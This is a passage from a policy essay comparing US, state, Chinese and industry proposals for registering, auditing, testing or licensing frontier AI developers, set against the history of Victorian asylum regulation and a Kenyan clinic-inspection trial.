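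This power would let the government stop a training run without waiting for a disaster, which answers part of the case for licensing. Unlike a licence, though, it protects nobody until the Secretary notices the danger. If the company challenges an order, the Secretary has to show that the evidence supports it. Much of that evidence would come from developers' own reports and from verifiers, who would have 72 hours to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary.

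Section 8 would also bar the president and all agencies from using another law to restrict a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers might welcome that protection. In June 2026, according to CSIS, the federal government used export controls to block non-citizens' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Whether the bill would prevent a similar order would depend on the government's stated reasons and how a court read them.

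### State laws and the bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act would largely replace state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports for AI developers. It would also bar states from requiring registration or approval before training if the purpose was to reduce catastrophic risks. The bill would probably end New York's register, although the state could argue that its existing obligations are not the "new substantive obligations" the bill forbids.

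The July text of the bill sets no end date for its restriction on state laws, although the press has described the restriction as temporary. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a June draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, and its *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still gave three years in September. The lack of an end date matters a great deal to anyone who supports a register as a first step, because if states cannot go further, only Congress can take the next one. Trahan herself told a Washington audience that the bill should "just be the start". Roll Call reports that the restriction has made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats.

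Supporters present the bill as protecting the public without burdening the whole industry. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says it would give developers "clear rules of the road". His Republican co-sponsor, Scott Franklin, stresses that it focuses on a handful of companies. The bill started with five co-sponsors from both parties. In *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, Baeza Garcia (2026) traces it to a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

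In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee, with no action since its introduction on 23 July. *No AI regulation until next year* (Mark, 2026) reported that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the main committee responsible, would not commit to a date for a vote and said it might not happen until next year. Like the Sanders–Casar bill, the Act faces President Trump's opposition to AI regulation and will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

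### California, Illinois and China

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have put duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers, and required a way to shut a model down completely. A year later he signed the state's present law, the less strict SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act). It requires published frameworks and incident reports, and it protects whistleblowers. The CSIS comparison does not mention a register in SB 53.

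Outside checks have been harder to agree on. California's legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it from the final text. A similar requirement in the first version of New York's RAISE Act was also dropped after fierce opposition. Both states now let developers decide whether to use an outside evaluator, as long as they disclose the choice. A Californian developer's framework tells readers what the company promised, but no outsider has to check what it did. Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which makes an outside check compulsory.

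China has had a compulsory filing system since March 2022. It first covered recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed, and now also covers public generative AI services. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file details of the service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The requirement applies to services offered to the public, so it may not cover a model that a company trains and uses only internally.

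The Chinese filing may also require a named officer responsible for algorithm security. If so, that officer would be closer to the resident medical officer of 1845 than anything in the American laws. But a name in the filing would show little about whether the officer could overrule an engineer or stop a launch.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI openly supported licensing in 2023, according to CSIS, but by 2026 its position was closer to the state laws. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint OpenAI published in June 2026, calls for published frameworks, yearly outside audits, incident reports, secure model weights and protection for whistleblowers. Under the proposal, federal law would replace state laws on the same risks. The blueprint does not include a register.

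OpenAI proposes adding a compulsory government test. Developers of the most capable models would have to submit them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, before public release. CAISI would test each model and its safeguards and recommend improvements, but could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

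This could put real pressure on a developer. If CAISI warned that a model could help someone make a biological weapon and the company released it anyway, customers would know, and so would a court if somebody later used the model that way. But the pressure would come too late to prevent theft or an accident during training. The plan also relies on CAISI being fast and well funded, because a developer could release its model without penalty if the office missed its deadline. A government could weaken the system by giving CAISI too few staff.

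OpenAI benefits from a system in which nobody can block its products, but its argument for expanding CAISI's role gradually is reasonable. CAISI needs experts, secure computers and good tests before it can use larger powers well, and OpenAI's plan would add responsibilities as CAISI gains these resources. People who expect dangerous models very soon will find this less persuasive, since CAISI might get the powers too late.

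### Offices, contacts and senior staff

The registers in the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act record a developer's offices and owners, but not where it trains its models. If a company based in San Francisco trained a model in a cloud company's data centre in Texas, the federal register would show the company's American offices but not the data centre, the number of chips in it or the model in training. An official who wanted to visit a training run would need other information, whereas an inspector in 1845 could use the register to find a hospital. New York could correct this more easily, because the N.Y. General Business Law lets the state office require further information in the statement.

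The named contacts also matter much less than they might seem to. The main contact's job is to receive enquiries from officials, and a lawyer or lobbyist who has never worked on a model could do it. Neither law requires this person to know anything about AI safety or makes them answerable for it. If a developer files a false statement, the company pays the fine, whereas the 1890 Lunacy Act could make a hospital's superintendent pay personally.

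The FRONTIER Act mentions senior staff responsible for safety only in its list of what the auditor must examine. The auditor's report must assess the "designation and empowerment" of the senior people who implement the framework, which seems to assume that such people exist. But the bill does not directly require a developer to appoint anyone, and it sets no qualifications and gives nobody the authority to stop a training run. If nobody had the job, the auditor could criticise the company, but it is unclear whether the company would have broken the law.

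The bill is stricter with outside reviewers than with the developer's own staff. The lead auditor has to sign the audit, and the verifier's lead partner has to certify that each assessment is accurate and leaves out nothing important, but nobody at the developer has to sign the framework or the report on a new model. Legislators could easily require a similar signature from a senior employee, though it would mean little unless that person also had the authority to delay a release.

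| Law or proposal | Registration | Written rules | Responsible professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Statement every two years, from January 2027 | Published framework, outside evaluation optional | None in the register, only contacts for enquiries |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yearly statement and fee for large developers | Published framework with minimum contents and a yearly audit | No required post, but the auditor assesses senior staff |
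| California, SB 53 | None reported | Published framework, outside evaluation optional | None reported |
| Illinois, SB 315 | None reported | Published framework, outside check compulsory | None reported |
| China, algorithm filing | Filing for certain public services | Self-assessment filed with the regulator | Possibly a security officer, unconfirmed |
| OpenAI blueprint (proposal) | None | Published framework with a yearly audit | None |

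## The case against licensing AI developers

Many opponents of licensing agree that frontier AI could be dangerous. But they doubt that officials can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and they expect that letting officials refuse licences would slow research, invite political favours and protect companies that are already licensed. Some would have the government test each finished model instead. Others would let private bodies certify developers, or would rely on lawsuits and competition.

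### What a licensing office could know

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026), Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects the comparison with medicines. A drug's chemistry is fixed, so a regulator can measure its risks in trials. A language model can receive an almost endless range of inputs, and nobody can list all the ways it might fail or estimate how likely each one is. Lyons gives the example of hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, which developers have worked on for years without eliminating. If developers can't predict their own models' failures, he argues, a government certificate would mostly give people a false sense of security.

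Lyons's argument is a good one against certifying that a model is safe in general, but it is weaker against narrower judgements. An official can check who has access to a model's weights, or ask the model 200 questions about making a nerve agent and have chemists mark the answers, without predicting everything else it might do. Most of the licence conditions that Smith proposed at RAND call for these narrower judgements. Lyons's argument is strongest against a licence to train, because officials would have no model to test.

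Other critics worry more about how officials would use the power to license. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) expects a vetting agency to fall under the industry's influence and to punish companies that the government dislikes. Because models produce text and images, an official who controls a release could also press the developer about its model's political opinions.

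The James Madison Institute, another free-market think tank, warns that government chokepoints expand if nobody restrains them. The hospital register fits this pattern. It began in 1845 as little more than a list, and by 1890 a hospital could not join it without official approval. But the change took 45 years, and the stricter register may have been better for patients.

### Testing finished models

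The main American alternative to a licence is to let the government examine each model shortly before its release. This approach grew out of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its new Mythos model was very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. President Trump planned to sign an order on the subject in May, but the plan collapsed after a few last-minute calls, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026). He signed a version of the order on 2 June.

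Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), security agencies build a classified set of tests for hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer together choose these organisations, which get the model early partly so that they can strengthen the computer systems of critical infrastructure.

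All of this is voluntary. The order sets no penalty for not taking part, and section 3(c) says that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits.

This system gives officials a real model to test and draws on the NSA, which probably knows things about foreign hackers that a company's own testers do not. It delays a developer that cooperates by a month at most, while a licence application could take much longer.

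The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The tests also cover only cyber abilities, so a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

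Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Act, S.5061, which would require developers to give the NSA access to models at least 21 days before release. As King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains, the bill would not require the government's approval or oblige the developer to fix anything. If the NSA found that a model helps criminals break into hospital networks, the developer could still release it after the 21 days, though the agency would have had that time to warn the hospitals.

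Warner also backed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a bill that would provide for 45 days of access. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a testing bill, has a wider scope. It would set up an Energy Department programme to track risks to national security, civil liberties and workers, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). It would be hard to test for all of these. Experts can check whether a model gives useful advice about explosives, but its effect on jobs depends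 on what thousands of employers later do with it. A year later, the two senators were still asking congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

A draft bill by Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar would go furthest. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would legally require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

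Unlike a licence, a power to block lets a developer release a model if the office is too slow to stop it. People should prefer the blocking power to a licence only if they fear bureaucracy more than accidents.

| Proposal | Must developers take part? | What the government sees | Can it stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Covered models, for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them | Not under the order |
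| Secure AI Act | Yes | Covered models, at least 21 days before release | No |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Yes, above a computing threshold | Models, before they go on the market | None reported |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Yes, for the most advanced models | Undecided | Yes, subject to a court challenge |

The negotiators did not publish a text in September. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by the end of the month, and that Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

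### Why critics call the voluntary framework a licence

The Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models ten days after Trump signed the order. The ban covered even foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably enforce the ban, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Fable also came back, with tighter safeguards, after Anthropic negotiated privately with the White House.

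Within six weeks of an order that disclaimed licensing, two leading developers had waited for the government's agreement before selling their best models to the public. Critics with very different politics see this as licensing. The Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, calls it "de facto licensing", and Londoño calls it "a licensing system in disguise". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer has to do to get permission.

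In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy explains how the framework gives developers incentives to cooperate even without a threat. The benchmark is classified, so a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by approaching the government. The government also helps to choose the trusted partners, so a developer that cooperates can gain an advantage over one that does not. Nothing compels developers to join, but Reddy thinks they are unlikely to ignore the framework after what happened to Anthropic.

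In Londoño's view this is worse than an open licensing system. An agency set up by Congress would have to publish its reasons and hear appeals. Anthropic says that officials had tested its model and assured it that the model was safe, and that the government later justified the export controls with verbal evidence. Forlini reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the finished framework (*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). That month, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats wrote to the administration about its opaque standards (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

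The critics are right about the effect, though the framework did not produce it alone. The export controls came from a separate law, and the government could have used them without the order. Some of the critics' warnings are also hypothetical. The Center for American Progress imagines the White House making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and excluding the Democratic National Committee, but cites no case of this.

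Just Security, a law and policy forum, argues that the administration could not lawfully impose a permit system without Congress, and that the courts would soon stop one. That may be true of a formal system, but a company whose main product is off the market has a strong reason to make a deal rather than wait for a court to rule.

This episode shows how a government can misuse control over releases, as opponents of licensing had predicted. It also shows that a government without a licensing law may improvise controls when a model alarms officials. If improvised control is the realistic alternative, a public licence with written standards and a right of appeal looks better than it would beside a truly free market. Londoño himself wants Congress to set clear limits and procedures by law, although he opposes anything as burdensome as the approval process for medicines.

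### Private certification

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by a private body that the government has authorised. The body would check that each developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for causing harm) over harm caused by customers misusing its model.

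If a criminal used a model to empty thousands of bank accounts and the victims sued the developer, a certified developer would have a defence, while an uncertified one would have to argue in court that it had been careful enough. That defence might not cover an accident like OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, because no customer misused anything.

Ball would have several private bodies compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. He thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and nobody yet knows which approach works best. Developers could, however, pick the most lenient body. Ball includes safeguards against this, and the government could withdraw a lax body's authorisation. But officials would have to recognise lax certification, so the government would still need some of the expertise that critics say it lacks. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers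 raise the same problem, though the largest developers would have to use them.

Ball also argues for regulating the company rather than the model. Developers change their models' weights almost weekly, and when they began to get large gains from reinforcement learning after pre-training, many legal thresholds failed to cover the new models. A company is easier to define, and a certifier could examine everything it does, including models it uses only internally. This is a good argument, but it supports licensing as much as Ball's position, since a government could also license the company. The 1845 hospital register also applied to institutions rather than treatments.

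The bargain works only if developers fear lawsuits. If certification costs $20 million a year, a developer that expects misuse claims to cost $50 million would gain by joining. One that expects claims of $5 million would not, and neither would a reckless start-up with few assets to lose. The system would therefore attract large, wealthy companies with reputations to protect. Some victims would lose the right to compensation, and so would bear part of the cost.

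### Industry-run bodies

American stockbrokers work under a stronger form of private regulation. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit, writes rules for brokers, examines them and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and approves its rules. A similar body for AI could hire engineers at industry salaries, change its rules faster than Congress can change a law, and cover its costs by charging its members.

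However, FINRA can discipline brokers because firms that deal in securities with the public generally have to join it, and they lose that business if it expels them. Unless Congress also made membership compulsory for AI developers, a developer that disliked a ruling could resign. But compulsory membership would mean that developers needed permission to operate after all, from a body that the industry ran.

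The industry's actual agreement is much looser. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but thinks it leaves important questions open. A "morally binding" commitment carries little legal risk. A signatory that skipped its audit would risk embarrassment, and perhaps the anger of a White House that had already shown how it could use export controls.

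Two weeks earlier, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety's political arm had written to Senate leaders opposing this approach. ARI (2026) and the other signatories argued that voluntary transparency goes "only as far as tech companies will allow". They wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits. They did not ask for licensing, and the Senate could meet all their demands while still letting developers train without permission.

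### Lawsuits and competition

Lyons would rely mostly on developers and the courts to manage AI's risks. His best evidence is how Anthropic handled its Mythos model. Anthropic found the model's hacking abilities in its own tests and held back the public release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave companies such as Amazon and Google access so that they could improve their defences. No law required any of this. Lyons argues that developers know their models best and have commercial reasons to be careful when the stakes are high. Lawsuits would punish careless developers, and over time the cases would show which abilities and design choices cause real injuries. The industry could then base its standards on that experience.

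The advantages of this approach are that nobody has to predict the harms, a judge hears evidence from both sides, and a small developer pays nothing unless it hurts someone. It may suit fraud, bad medical advice and other harms that are common enough to produce many cases and small enough for a company to pay for.

Litigation is poorly suited to rare disasters. The damage could exceed everything the developer owns, and courts develop rules in response to injuries, so someone has to be hurt first. A lawsuit can also take years, while developers release new models every few months. Lyons concedes that the process is slow and messy, but does not explain how it would deal with a harm that must not happen even once.

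Mythos is also a single case, involving a company that markets itself on safety. A rival with less money or fewer scruples might have released the same model. Anthropic showed restraint, but its judgement did not settle the matter. When it widened access to Mythos and Fable in June, someone outside the company reported a way round Fable's safeguards, and the government intervened. People can reasonably disagree about whether the government overreacted.

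### Whether a licence protects those who already have one

Lyons's economic objection is that the cost of getting approval is hardest on newcomers, because a start-up cannot spread it over billions of dollars of sales as a large company can. He notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, and quotes the economist Harold Demsetz's remark that utilities have often sought regulation because of "the inconvenience of competition". Lyons accepts, however, that Altman may have been sincere. OpenAI had also stopped asking for licences by 2026, which suggests that even if it once saw them as a good way to keep rivals out, it no longer did.

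The cost of applying for a licence matters more if the law sets a lower threshold. The example run of 10^26 operations in the opening section took about 70 million chip-hours. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the run costs about $140 million, before salaries and failed experiments. A $10 million licence application would add 7 per cent to that, and a company that can raise $140 million can probably raise $150 million. At ControlAI's threshold of 10^25 operations, the run costs only $14 million, and the same application would add about 70 per cent.

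The main reply to the monopoly objection is that few organisations train at the frontier anyway. The Center for American Progress puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead. The price of chips already keeps most newcomers out, and a high threshold would exempt university groups and ordinary start-ups. The FRONTIER Act's spending threshold would exempt even more newcomers.

Ball answers that the frontier moves. He expects an ability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper computing, which lets smaller companies reach a fixed threshold that lawmakers meant for the largest ones. The rest comes from better methods, which let a developer build an equally capable model with fewer operations. A fixed threshold can therefore catch small companies whose models are no longer remarkable while missing new models that are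 dangerous. A regulator could adjust the threshold every year, but established companies would then lobby the regulator each time.

Delay may hurt newcomers more than fees do. A start-up that spends $20 million a month on staff and chips would spend $120 million while waiting six months for a decision. An established developer could keep selling its existing model during the same wait. A deadline for decisions would reduce this problem, though an office under time pressure might approve models it did not understand.

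Secret standards put smaller developers at a further disadvantage. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish its framework after officials had shown it to a selected group of companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Unless a start-up can read the rules, it can't budget for expensive requirements or prepare for a test that only its larger competitors have seen.

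Several licensing plans would require developers to monitor how people use their models. Ball points out that this is often impossible once anyone can download a model. No threshold solves this problem for developers that publish their weights. A strict monitoring requirement would in effect ban open-weight frontier models. A ban might be justified if the models were dangerous enough, but free models are also one of the main limits on what the leading companies can charge.

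Victorian England tried a much cruder restriction. Section 207 of the Lunacy Act 1890 (Irish Statute Book) banned licences for new private asylums. The authorities could renew an existing licence for owners who had run their asylum well, or for their "successors in business", but the asylum could not take more patients than its old licence allowed. In 1891 some doctors said these rules had created a valuable monopoly.

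The complaint about the 1845 rules was understandable. Anyone who wanted to enter the trade had to buy an asylum that already had a licence, so the seller could charge for the licence as well as the building. A popular asylum could not expand, so its owner had to turn families away or raise fees. But the complaint came only a year after the Act, too early to show what happened to fees or to the number of asylums, and a doctor who had hoped to open one had an obvious reason to object.

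The monopoly also had limits. Charitable hospitals could still apply for registration, so families had some choice outside the licensed houses. A licence lasted at most 13 months, and the Lord Chancellor could revoke it on the recommendation of the Commissioners or magistrates. An owner who could never get another licence had more to lose from a bad inspection. The ban may therefore have given owners a reason to treat patients better, even as it let them charge more.

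The 1890 monopoly came from a ban on newcomers, which most AI licensing plans do not include. Smith and ControlAI, for example, would license any developer that met the conditions. The closest equivalent is the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. If companies could keep selling their existing models while nobody could train a new one, the present leaders would be in much the same position as the asylum owners of 1890 until the new department began issuing charters.

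## Whether a register works without inspection and the power to close

With a register, officials know where to look, but whether it protects anyone depends on what they do next. English asylums are a useful case because Parliament added the other powers one at a time. Private madhouses had licences from 1774, more regular visits in London from 1828 and a national inspectorate from 1845. Hospitals did not have to pass a real test to register, or face a real threat of closure, until 1890.

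### Licences and visits before 1845

The first licensing system was little more than a register. In an 1845 Commons debate recorded in Hansard, a speaker complained that the 1774 Act gave nobody the power to refuse a licence, revoke one or punish an offence. The Act required only one visit a year and, according to another passage of the debate, many houses had received none.

The London board of 1828 visited more often, but it was easily satisfied. According to Mellett, it licensed 38 houses in its first year and found "a most ready attention" to its suggestions among their owners. By the board's own account, between 1832 and 1836 it met every reasonable request from patients and remedied every evil it found, where a remedy was practicable. It first recorded a flagrant illegality at the end of 1837, and even then could not obtain redress. Outside London, magistrates made the visits. At the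 Lancaster asylum in the 1830s, they usually came alone and left one-line remarks such as "All appears in good order".

Parliament extended the board's reach beyond London in 1842, and in a national survey two years later the board found the leg-irons and unglazed cells described in the opening section. Conditions may have been worse outside London, so the survey doesn't prove that the board's earlier reports were wrong. But the board had licensed the London houses itself, which gave it a reason to keep finding them satisfactory.

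### Six inspectors for the whole country

The six salaried Commissioners of 1845 were much busier. In their first eighteen months, according to Mellett, they held 107 board meetings, made 409 asylum inspections, travelled 10,776 miles and examined 17,749 patients in person, almost 3,000 for each inspector. They also visited 492 workhouses. By January 1847 they knew of nearly 9,000 lunatics in workhouses across England and Wales, including workhouses they had not yet visited.

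How often the Commissioners visited depended on the institution. A licensed house in London had six visits a year, four by a pair of Commissioners and two by one alone. Under the law, public asylums were supposed to be visited every year, but Prestwich in Lancashire went almost nineteen months without a visit in 1875 and 1876. Successive visits to the workhouse at Ashton-under-Lyne took place in 1849, 1852 and 1856.

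Meanwhile the number of patients grew. *The Parliamentary Inquiry Concerning Lunatics*, a journal article of October 1860, reprints an official count of 35,982 lunatics at the start of 1859. That was about 15,000 more than in 1844, although better counting explained part of the rise. There were still six inspectors. Their chairman, Lord Shaftesbury, did not want more, because he thought a larger board could not get through its business.

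In a big asylum a visit could be shallow. Two Commissioners at Lancaster noted that the case books showed proper attention to patients, "as far as we had time to examine them". Commissioners seldom saw patients who were working on an asylum's farm. John Bucknill, a prominent asylum doctor, pointed out that the patients most likely to benefit from leaving, those who were quiet and had nearly recovered, were the least likely to ask for an interview.

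Inspectors also found it hard to surprise institutions. James Wilkes, one of the Commissioners, told the 1877 inquiry that when several institutions stood close together, some always had warning. At one house in South Wales, the superintendent cheerfully admitted that an attendant had spotted the inspectors at Neath station and given the staff time to prepare.

The list of lunatics also had large gaps, mostly because it relied on people reporting themselves. Anyone paid to keep a single lunatic at home was supposed to notify the Commissioners, but after eighteen months the Commissioners knew of only 200 such patients in the country and suspected that many keepers were avoiding the requirement. Some workhouse masters left insane inmates off the lists they gave inspectors because those inmates were useful workers.

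Even an admission of keeping a patient might not lead to a visit. In 1845 a quack doctor called Quail, who was himself mentally ill, pestered the London office and admitted that he was keeping a feeble-minded woman for payment. Nobody checked on her until another doctor reported her ill-treatment about a year later. The Commissioners' annual report implied that they had known nothing about it. A petition to Parliament, rather than an inspection, seems to have raised the alarm about Haydock Lodge, a Lancashire asylum. Hansard's *The Haydock Lodge Lunatic Asylum* quotes the petition's claim that people connected with the Poor Law Commission had set up the asylum as a speculation and that a former Assistant Commissioner managed it.

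### How seldom the Commissioners used their powers

In their first year, the Commissioners thought it necessary to revoke only one licence, that of a house near York. Mellett finds this figure unbelievable. In their early months they made one night visit and used their power over patients' diets twice. They could order a patient's release, but first suggested it to the family or the parish, which usually agreed.

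Some houses did go out of business. *State of Lunacy in England*, an article on one of the Commissioners' reports, mentions four closures and one new licence outside London in a single year. It is unclear whether inspectors had anything to do with the closures.

Outside London, magistrates controlled licensing, and the Commissioners could only make requests. By 1850 the Commissioners had repeatedly found Belle Vue House in Devizes defective, and they urged the local magistrates not to renew its licence. The magistrates' chairman did not answer the letter, and the house got its licence two years in a row. In 1863 an attendant at Lancaster broke the asylum's rules by using undue force, and a patient died. The Commissioners could not persuade the magistrates to do more than mildly reprimand the attendant.

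The inspectors were also reluctant to use the powers they had. Wilkes told the 1859 inquiry that it was hard to tell an owner who had committed no offence, "I will reduce you to beggary". He admitted that the Commissioners had "erred upon the side of lenity" and had relied on persuasion until he lost all patience. Refusing a licence was such a severe penalty that the owner of a merely bad house could expect to keep it open.

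Prosecutions were rare as well. When poor-law officers illegally took lunatics to workhouses instead of asylums, the Commissioners often declined to sue because they thought the officers were under pressure from the local boards that employed them. In 1898 a medical journal was pleased that the Commissioners had won a conviction, "even in one case", for taking in a lunatic unlawfully. The defendant, whose case appears in *Harward v the Guardians of the Hackney Union and Frost*, had not known the law, and the judge did not punish her. According to a question that the MP Josiah Wedgwood put to the Home Secretary, recorded in Hansard (1920), only certain officials could bring cases under the 1890 Act or authorise others to do so, unless the government's law officers consented. He alleged that the Commissioners' successors had admitted offences at a Northampton hospital and refused to prosecute.

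Persuasion had some effect. A strongly worded circular in January 1846 got superintendents to keep the case books that the law required, and after a year the Commissioners reported a great improvement in asylums, though they were judging their own work. Mellett concludes that they had authority without much power. Conscientious staff listened to them, but the rest could often ignore them without serious consequences.

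### What the parliamentary inquiries found

A Commons committee investigated the system in 1859 and 1860. Its report, which *The Parliamentary Inquiry Concerning Lunatics* quotes at length, approved of the public asylums and found unjustified confinement "extremely rare". The committee was less happy with licensed houses, several of which were unsuitable but had held licences for years. Holding a licence that long raised the value of the property and made renewal difficult to refuse. Workhouses were worse, and the committee wanted the Commissioners to visit the lunatics in them at least once a year.

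The second inquiry, in 1877 and 1878, was narrower and examined whether the law protected people from wrongful confinement. After hearing evidence for 27 days, the committee decided that "allegations of mala fides, or of serious abuses, were not substantiated". *The lunacy laws*, an article of the time, reprints this conclusion along with the Commissioners' satisfied response. The finding gives little evidence of how well the asylums treated people who really were ill. The inspectors were also not always reliable witnesses. Mellett describes one Commissioner's 1873 report on the illegal committal of a sane woman in Manchester as "blatantly dishonest", although he thinks the Commissioners in general came across as smug rather than corrupt.

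The rest of the Commissioners' response is better evidence about registers, because they had run the hospital register for more than thirty years and now told the Lord Chancellor that it gave them too little control. They made no charges against the existing hospitals, which they thought mostly well managed. But they warned that under a weak committee, a charity could easily become a business run for its resident staff, with none of the controls that applied to the owner of a licensed house. They had been obliged to register any hospital that applied, and they wanted registration to be at their discretion and not "compulsory, as at present".

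Regulators tend to ask for more power. In 1866 a medical review, quoted by Mellett, had complained that the Commissioners' "constant aim" was to add to theirs. But this request was specific. The Commissioners wanted to inspect a hospital before registering it, see its plans and audited accounts, and stop it from taking new patients if it wilfully neglected its regulations. They also wanted to be able to close it if it did not improve within six months.

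### What the 1890 Act added

Parliament gave them most of this. Under section 231 of the Lunacy Act 1890, printed in the Irish Statute Book's *Provisions for registration of hospitals in which lunatics are received*, the Commissioners could send someone to inspect a hospital that applied for registration before deciding whether to object. A hospital that passed this stage received the six-month provisional certificate described in the opening section. The complete certificate set a maximum number of male and female patients. A hospital without a complete certificate could not keep any lunatics after its provisional one ran out, and a superintendent who broke the terms committed a crime.

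Closing a hospital took longer. Section 237, published in the Irish Statute Book as *Powers for enforcing regulations of hospitals*, required the Commissioners to first tell the hospital what was wrong and what to do about it. If the hospital had not complied after six months, it had fourteen days to explain why. The Commissioners could then close it only if a Secretary of State agreed.

Other sections dealt with more specific breaches. The owner of a licensed house forfeited £50 for every patient above the limit in its licence (Irish Statute Book). A hospital superintendent committed an offence by lodging patients in a building that was missing from the plans the Commissioners held (Irish Statute Book, section 233). Penalties like these are easier to use than closure because they fit the size of the offence and do not force every patient to leave.

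However, hospitals already on the register did not have to reapply and pass the new entry test, although the Commissioners could now close one that neglected its regulations. An AI licensing law that exempted existing developers would have a much bigger gap, since those developers make almost all frontier models.

The asylum record is good evidence that the people running a bare register found it inadequate. It can't show how many patients the later powers helped, because nobody compared similar asylums with and without inspection. Two modern studies make that sort of comparison.

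### A randomised trial in Kenya

Before 2016, Kenyan health officials inspected about 4 per cent of clinics and hospitals a year, mostly after complaints or serious accidents. When researchers looked for facilities in three counties, they found that 202 of the 938 on the government's register no longer existed, and that 379 others were operating without being on it. More than half of the private providers had no valid licence.

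*Randomized Regulation* (Bedoya, Das and Dolinger, 2022) reports a trial of a stricter system, run with the Kenyan government. The researchers grouped all 1,348 facilities in these counties into 273 local markets, then randomly assigned 186 markets to the new inspections and 87 to the old system. Inspectors scored each facility out of 100, using a checklist of 471 items that ranged from sterile supplies to waste disposal. Facilities that scored 10 or less, or had no licence, were recommended for closure. Those that scored 11 to 40 had three months to improve, and those that scored 41 to 60 had six. In about half of the inspected markets, officials also posted each facility's grade where patients could see it.

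Several months after the inspections ended, facilities in the inspected markets scored 5.2 points higher than the others, which averaged 35.5. That difference of 0.49 standard deviations would move a typical facility from the middle to just inside the top third. Private facilities improved more than public ones. The biggest gains were in buildings, equipment and supplies, which cost money, and the smallest were in written operating procedures, which a clinic could print and post. Prices for the average patient did not rise noticeably.

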